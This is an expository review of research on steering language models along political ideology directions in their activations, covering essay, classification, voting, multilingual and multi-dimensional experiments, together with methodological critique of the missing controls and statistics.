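Several researchers have steered language models along left–right ideology, though nobody appears to have fully erased it from a model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. It can make the model's writing clearly more liberal or conservative, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the differences that normally occur along that direction.

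### What adding a direction tests

Kim and colleagues steer a model by replacing the activation x of an attention head with

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the weight vector of the head's ideology probe, σ is the estimated standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength of the edit. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative α more liberal. They apply the edit at every generated token, in the K heads whose probes performed best.

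The additive model of stance, s = b·z + c, helps explain what steering can reveal. Suppose again that the later layers compute the stance as a linear function of the activation, s = a·x + k. Adding a fixed vector u to every activation then changes s by a·u for every user. In the worked example, the model scored 6.0 with a liberal persona and 2.4 with a conservative one. A rightward push might lower these scores to 5.0 and 1.4, leaving the difference at 3.6. Steering would then have changed the average stance, c, but not b, which measures how the model responds to the user's ideology.

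Steering can also provide information about b under strict conditions. If the model is linear, its answers to right- and left-wing prompts differ by a·d, where d is the difference between the prompts' average activations. Adding d to the activations changes the stance by the same amount, so it measures how much the output depends on whatever separates the two groups of prompts, including any difference in topic or style. The political experiments don't meet these conditions because the vectors they add differ from d in direction, size, or both.

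Pushing along a probe's weights can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses ideology. In the two-activation model, the output depends only on x₂, but the best probe puts all its weight on x₁, so pushing along its weights has no effect on the output. Adding a large multiple of (1, 1), the direction in which the average activation shifts with ideology, makes nearly every answer "conservative".

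Steering can also succeed along a direction that has no role in the model's ordinary answers. Suppose the activation has a third number, x₃, which is close to zero for every real politician, and the output is the sign of x₂ + x₃. Normally x₃ is too small to affect the answer, but adding 5 to it makes nearly every answer "conservative". A direction fitted to a few hundred examples can include components like x₃ by accident, and a large α magnifies them.

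### Swapping the ideology component between prompts

Activation patching, introduced earlier, avoids extreme values by swapping the ideology component between two real prompts, such as one from a liberal user and one from a conservative. If u is an ideology direction of length one, the edited activation for the liberal user's prompt is

x′(lib) = x(lib) + [u·x(con) − u·x(lib)]u

Suppose the component along the direction u is −1.2 for the liberal prompt and 0.9 for the conservative one, and nearly all prompts fall between −2 and 2. Replacing the liberal value with the conservative one adds 2.1 and gives 0.9, which is within the usual range. Steering by adding 20 would instead give 18.8, and the later layers may never have received a value that large during training.

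The researcher can express the result as a share of the difference between the liberal and conservative users' scores. If that difference is 3.6 points and the swap lowers the liberal user's score from 6.0 to 4.2, it has transferred half of the difference. The reverse swap should raise the conservative user's score. A swap between two liberal users or along a random direction should change little.

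If two prompts have the same component along u, the swap changes nothing. Any effect must come from variation that real prompts produce, which is what a test of normal reliance needs. However, the rest of the activation still comes from the liberal user's prompt, so the combination may be unusual even when each part is normal. The choice of direction also matters, because in the two-activation model a swap along the probe's weights would have no effect, just as steering along them has none. The experiments that follow all add a vector instead of swapping a component.

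### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b write essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change. Each essay began "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They steered the models at seven strengths from −30 to 30, using six different numbers of attention heads from 16 to 96. This gave 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads. GPT-4o rated the political slant of each essay on a 7-point scale.

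With 64 to 96 attention heads edited, the correlation between steering strength and conservative slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Editing more heads had a larger effect. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, highest for immigration and abortion and lower for issues such as free speech and trust in science.

Kim and colleagues do not report testing random or unrelated directions, but general damage to the text is an unlikely explanation for the trend. If large pushes only degraded the text, −30 and 30 should affect its slant similarly. Instead, the essays became steadily more conservative from one end of the range to the other, particularly in Llama-2.

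A control that steers along an unrelated direction would be more informative here than one that steers along a random direction. When steered rightward, Llama-2 wrote an essay on same-sex marriage that appealed to the Bible, and steering towards religiosity might have had the same result. In the essay, Llama-2 first wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The steering seems to have added conservative content to the model's usual answer without fully replacing it.

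The ratings also combine an essay's position with its framing. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-2 on two events that happened after its training data ended, giving it a list of facts about each. Across 21 essays per event, the correlation was 0.479 for a 2024 US law supporting nuclear energy and 0.470 for the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. In the examples they print, the model supported the nuclear law whether they steered it left or right. It emphasised equity and communities harmed by pollution when steered left, and independence from Russia and China when steered right. A rater could score these essays very differently even though they take the same position on the law.

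Steering is useful only within a limited range of strengths. Beyond 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 percent of responses from each of the three models to be coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion became a few words about being unable to work, repeated over and over. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the strength between −30 and 30, but activations near those limits may already be far from normal.

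### Early and late layers

Kim and colleagues also compared pushes in layers 1 to 21 of Llama-2 with pushes in layers 22 to 32. The correlation between the strength of the push and the slant of the output was 0.540 in the earlier layers and −0.022 in the later ones, where the push had no detectable effect. Yet some heads in the later layers encode ideology well, including one in layer 26 whose probe correlation of 0.840 was the seventh highest among the model's 1,024 heads.

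The later heads may encode ideology that nothing downstream uses, like x₁ in the two-activation model. Another possibility is that by layer 22 the model has already computed most of what determines the next word. The later heads would then reflect that earlier computation, and steering them would not change its result.

On either interpretation, the signal in the later heads does not determine an essay's position. The interpretations differ on whether the model used ideology at an earlier stage. The effect of early steering doesn't settle this, because it shows only that those directions can change the output.

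The late result may also have more mundane causes. Kim and colleagues used 96 heads in this comparison but do not report how many were in each part of the model. Most of Llama-2's best heads are in its middle layers. If the researchers divided the 96 best heads between the two parts, the later group was probably smaller, and editing fewer heads has less effect. The probe weights may have been the wrong directions to push along. A rating of a whole essay can also miss small changes in word probabilities.

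Steering with random directions would help test the timing explanation. If large random edits in layers 22 to 32 also leave the content of essays unchanged, the failure of the ideology directions reflects the weak influence of late edits in general and is little evidence about ideology. If random edits do change the content, that failure is more significant.

A researcher could also steer the early heads while holding the later heads' ideology components at their unedited values. If the essays still moved right, the shift would not require the later signal. Vicuna would suit this experiment because five of its top ten heads, including the best, are in layer 22 or later.

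### Labelling other people's bias

Zhang applied the same steering formula to a classification task. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence policy statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B then classified each statement as leaning liberal or conservative.

With 32 heads edited, a strong leftward push made Llama-2 label most statements conservative, and a strong rightward push made it label most of them liberal. Zhang interprets this as a change in the model's own position, so that a model that has moved left labels the same statement as further to the right.

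The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative value means that steering the model toward one side led it to place more statements on the other side.

| Model | 8 heads edited | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
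| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(Zhang's stated coding, in which liberal labels have the higher number, would reverse these signs. The explanation that accompanies the results supports the reading given here.)

The correlations for Llama 3.1 are mostly positive, so pushing it leftward led it to label more statements liberal. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and the bias it perceives in others along the same axis. In a 2026 master's thesis that includes the same correlations, Zhang attributes this to fine-tuning.

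A simpler explanation is that the results are unstable. The correlation fell from 0.88 with 8 heads to 0.43 with 16 and −0.55 with 32, then rose to 0.94 with 64. The sets of heads are nested, so the best 32 include the best 16. If the two kinds of ideology shared an axis, editing more heads should preserve or strengthen a positive correlation. Qwen's correlation also changed sign, at 16 heads, which a shared axis doesn't explain.

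Each correlation uses at most seven points, one average label for each strength. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Three of Llama 3.1's five correlations pass this threshold, all of them positive. The reversal may therefore be real for some numbers of heads, but these correlations are weak evidence for a single axis.

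The strongest steering, at α = −30 and 30, also has a disproportionate influence on the correlation. These two strengths account for 64 percent of the variation in α (1,800 of 2,800 when squared and summed), and the models' output is least reliable there. A correlation also does not measure the size of an effect. It would be 1 even if the average label rose by just 0.01 at each step.

Zhang's paper concludes that the ideology directions are "functionally engaged" because steering along them affects several tasks. But steering can shift the average label without changing how well the model distinguishes liberal statements from conservative ones. Comparing the labels for statements by Democrats and Republicans at each steering strength would show whether steering changes that ability.

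There is also no comparison with random or unrelated directions. Steering the model rightward might simply make the word "liberal" more probable, since conservatives often use it as a criticism. Nonpolitical statements would test this. If the steered model also labelled sentences about the weather "liberal", steering would have changed its word choice rather than its judgement of bias.

### Simulated votes, rewrites and images

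Steering affected the simulated votes much less. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and began the answer with "The person would most likely vote for". Zhang kept the steering strength at or below 20 because a strength of 30 often made the output incoherent.

The liberal persona kept choosing Joe Biden. The conservative persona's votes varied more, but the direction depended on the model. Steering to the right produced more votes for Donald Trump in Llama 3.1 and more votes for Biden in Llama-2. Zhang describes Qwen's votes as relatively flat in the 2025 paper but as shifting weakly to the right in the thesis, so any effect was probably small.

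Zhang suggests that votes may depend on information outside the left–right direction, such as a voter's demographics or social identity. Zhang also suggests that training on human feedback made the models harder to steer on elections. In the thesis, Zhang adds that the persona may influence the activations too strongly for steering to overcome.

Another, simpler explanation is that the stated identity makes the answer obvious, in which case the steady votes for Biden are not evidence against the use of ideology. Prompts without a persona would help separate these explanations. If the votes then responded to steering, the stated identity had probably kept them stable. Kim and colleagues' essay prompts had no persona, and the essays did respond to steering.

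Zhang also asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 judged the rewrites to be further left than the unedited model's after a push of −30, and further right after a push of 30. For a statement about transgender rights, the leftward rewrite added a reference to "systemic oppression", while the rightward one was incoherent. Steering can therefore override an instruction to be neutral, but this doesn't show what determines which wording the unedited model treats as neutral.

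In the thesis, Zhang extended steering to images, using Janus-Pro, which generates text and images with the same transformer. The directions came from a probe trained on politicians' names. In the pictures of Hillary Clinton, she wore a high-collared Zhongshan suit (a Mao suit) after a push of 100 to the left and a black leather jacket after a push of 100 to the right. Members of Congress from either party don't dress like this, so the pushes probably went far beyond the differences between the lawmakers who defined the direction. The evidence is individual pictures, without ratings or a random-direction control.

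### Steering in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along the difference between its average activations on liberal and conservative statements, instead of along probe weights. They calculated this difference for each attention head from 1,280 English statements of each kind. They then steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, and gave the model the Political Compass Test.

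At a steering strength of 25, the model's answers in English moved towards the intended side in all 11 versions of the prompt. The English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the directions capture more than English political vocabulary.

The push was enormous by normal standards. In this study the direction has length one, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, so a strength of 25 moves each activation by 25 standard deviations. To compare this with the natural difference between liberal and conservative statements, let D be the distance between their averages. For two groups of equal size,

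σ² = (variance within the groups) + (D/2)²

so D can never be larger than 2σ. If the researchers calculated σ from the same statements, the push was at least 12.5 times the distance between the average liberal and average conservative statement.

Steering this strongly often made the model refuse or give irrelevant answers in languages other than English. The table gives the average number of such responses to the test's 62 propositions at a strength of 25.

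| Language | No steering | Conservative push | Liberal push |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Steering in the liberal direction made more than half of the Turkish answers unusable, which could distort the political scores. If unusable answers add nothing to the total, they move a model's score towards the centre of the compass. A left-leaning model would then appear to move right even if it gave no right-wing answers. The English results are more reliable because nearly all the answers remained usable.

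Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that ideological representations are "causally manipulable". Their experiment supports this in the literal sense that changing the activations changed the answers. It doesn't show that ordinary differences along the ideology directions determine the unedited model's answers, and they report no test with random or unrelated directions.

They also take the consistent shifts as evidence that certain heads disproportionately influence political perspective. To show this, they would need to steer the same number of other heads and find a smaller effect. Some of the heads they chose may have contributed little. The most accurate probe was in layer 30 of 32, and several layers from 26 onward had probes above 80 percent accuracy, but steering late layers had no effect on the essays in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Steering the early and late heads separately would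 show whether the same is true of Llama 3.1.

### Four political dimensions

A single left–right direction can combine positions that do not always go together. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* uses separate learned directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. On economic questions, for example, the left-wing position favored equality and the right-wing position favored the market. The researchers used statements that GPT-4o wrote from both sides about events in 970 news headlines, and tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

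At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, which the researchers classify as right-wing. Steering towards economic equality at that layer would therefore also move the activations towards civil authority. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17, so the political meaning of steering along a direction can depend on the layer.

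The researchers then steered Mistral-7B in layers 15 to 25 and examined the results with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to show which words they make most likely. The prompt asked about the social impact of taxing the rich more to help the poor. Without steering, the model favoured a positive answer. Steering to the right made "negative" a leading candidate in the later layers, but in the last two it was replaced by "subject", possibly the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

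In this case, steering changed the intermediate activations in the intended direction, but the final layers did not turn the change into a right-wing answer. If the researchers had measured only the output, they might have concluded that steering had failed. They compare this with guardrail behaviour, in which a model's answer differs from the one its internal activations favour. However, the logit lens shows which words an activation would favour if the model stopped at that layer, and an intermediate preference for "negative" may not be an opinion that the last layers suppress.

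Steering did change longer answers. When asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, Mistral discussed the harms of inheritance when steered left and defended it when steered right. The rightward answer still mentioned some concerns at a steering strength of 1.5 and was less coherent at 2.5.

The inheritance example compares a leftward push, a rightward push and no push, so it doesn't show what a random vector of the same size would do. The four dimensions could also serve as controls for one another. If a push towards traditional social values changed answers about inheritance as much as a push towards the market did, the effect would reflect a general right-wing lean. If only the push towards the market had an effect, the direction would be specific to economics, but the unedited model might not rely on it.
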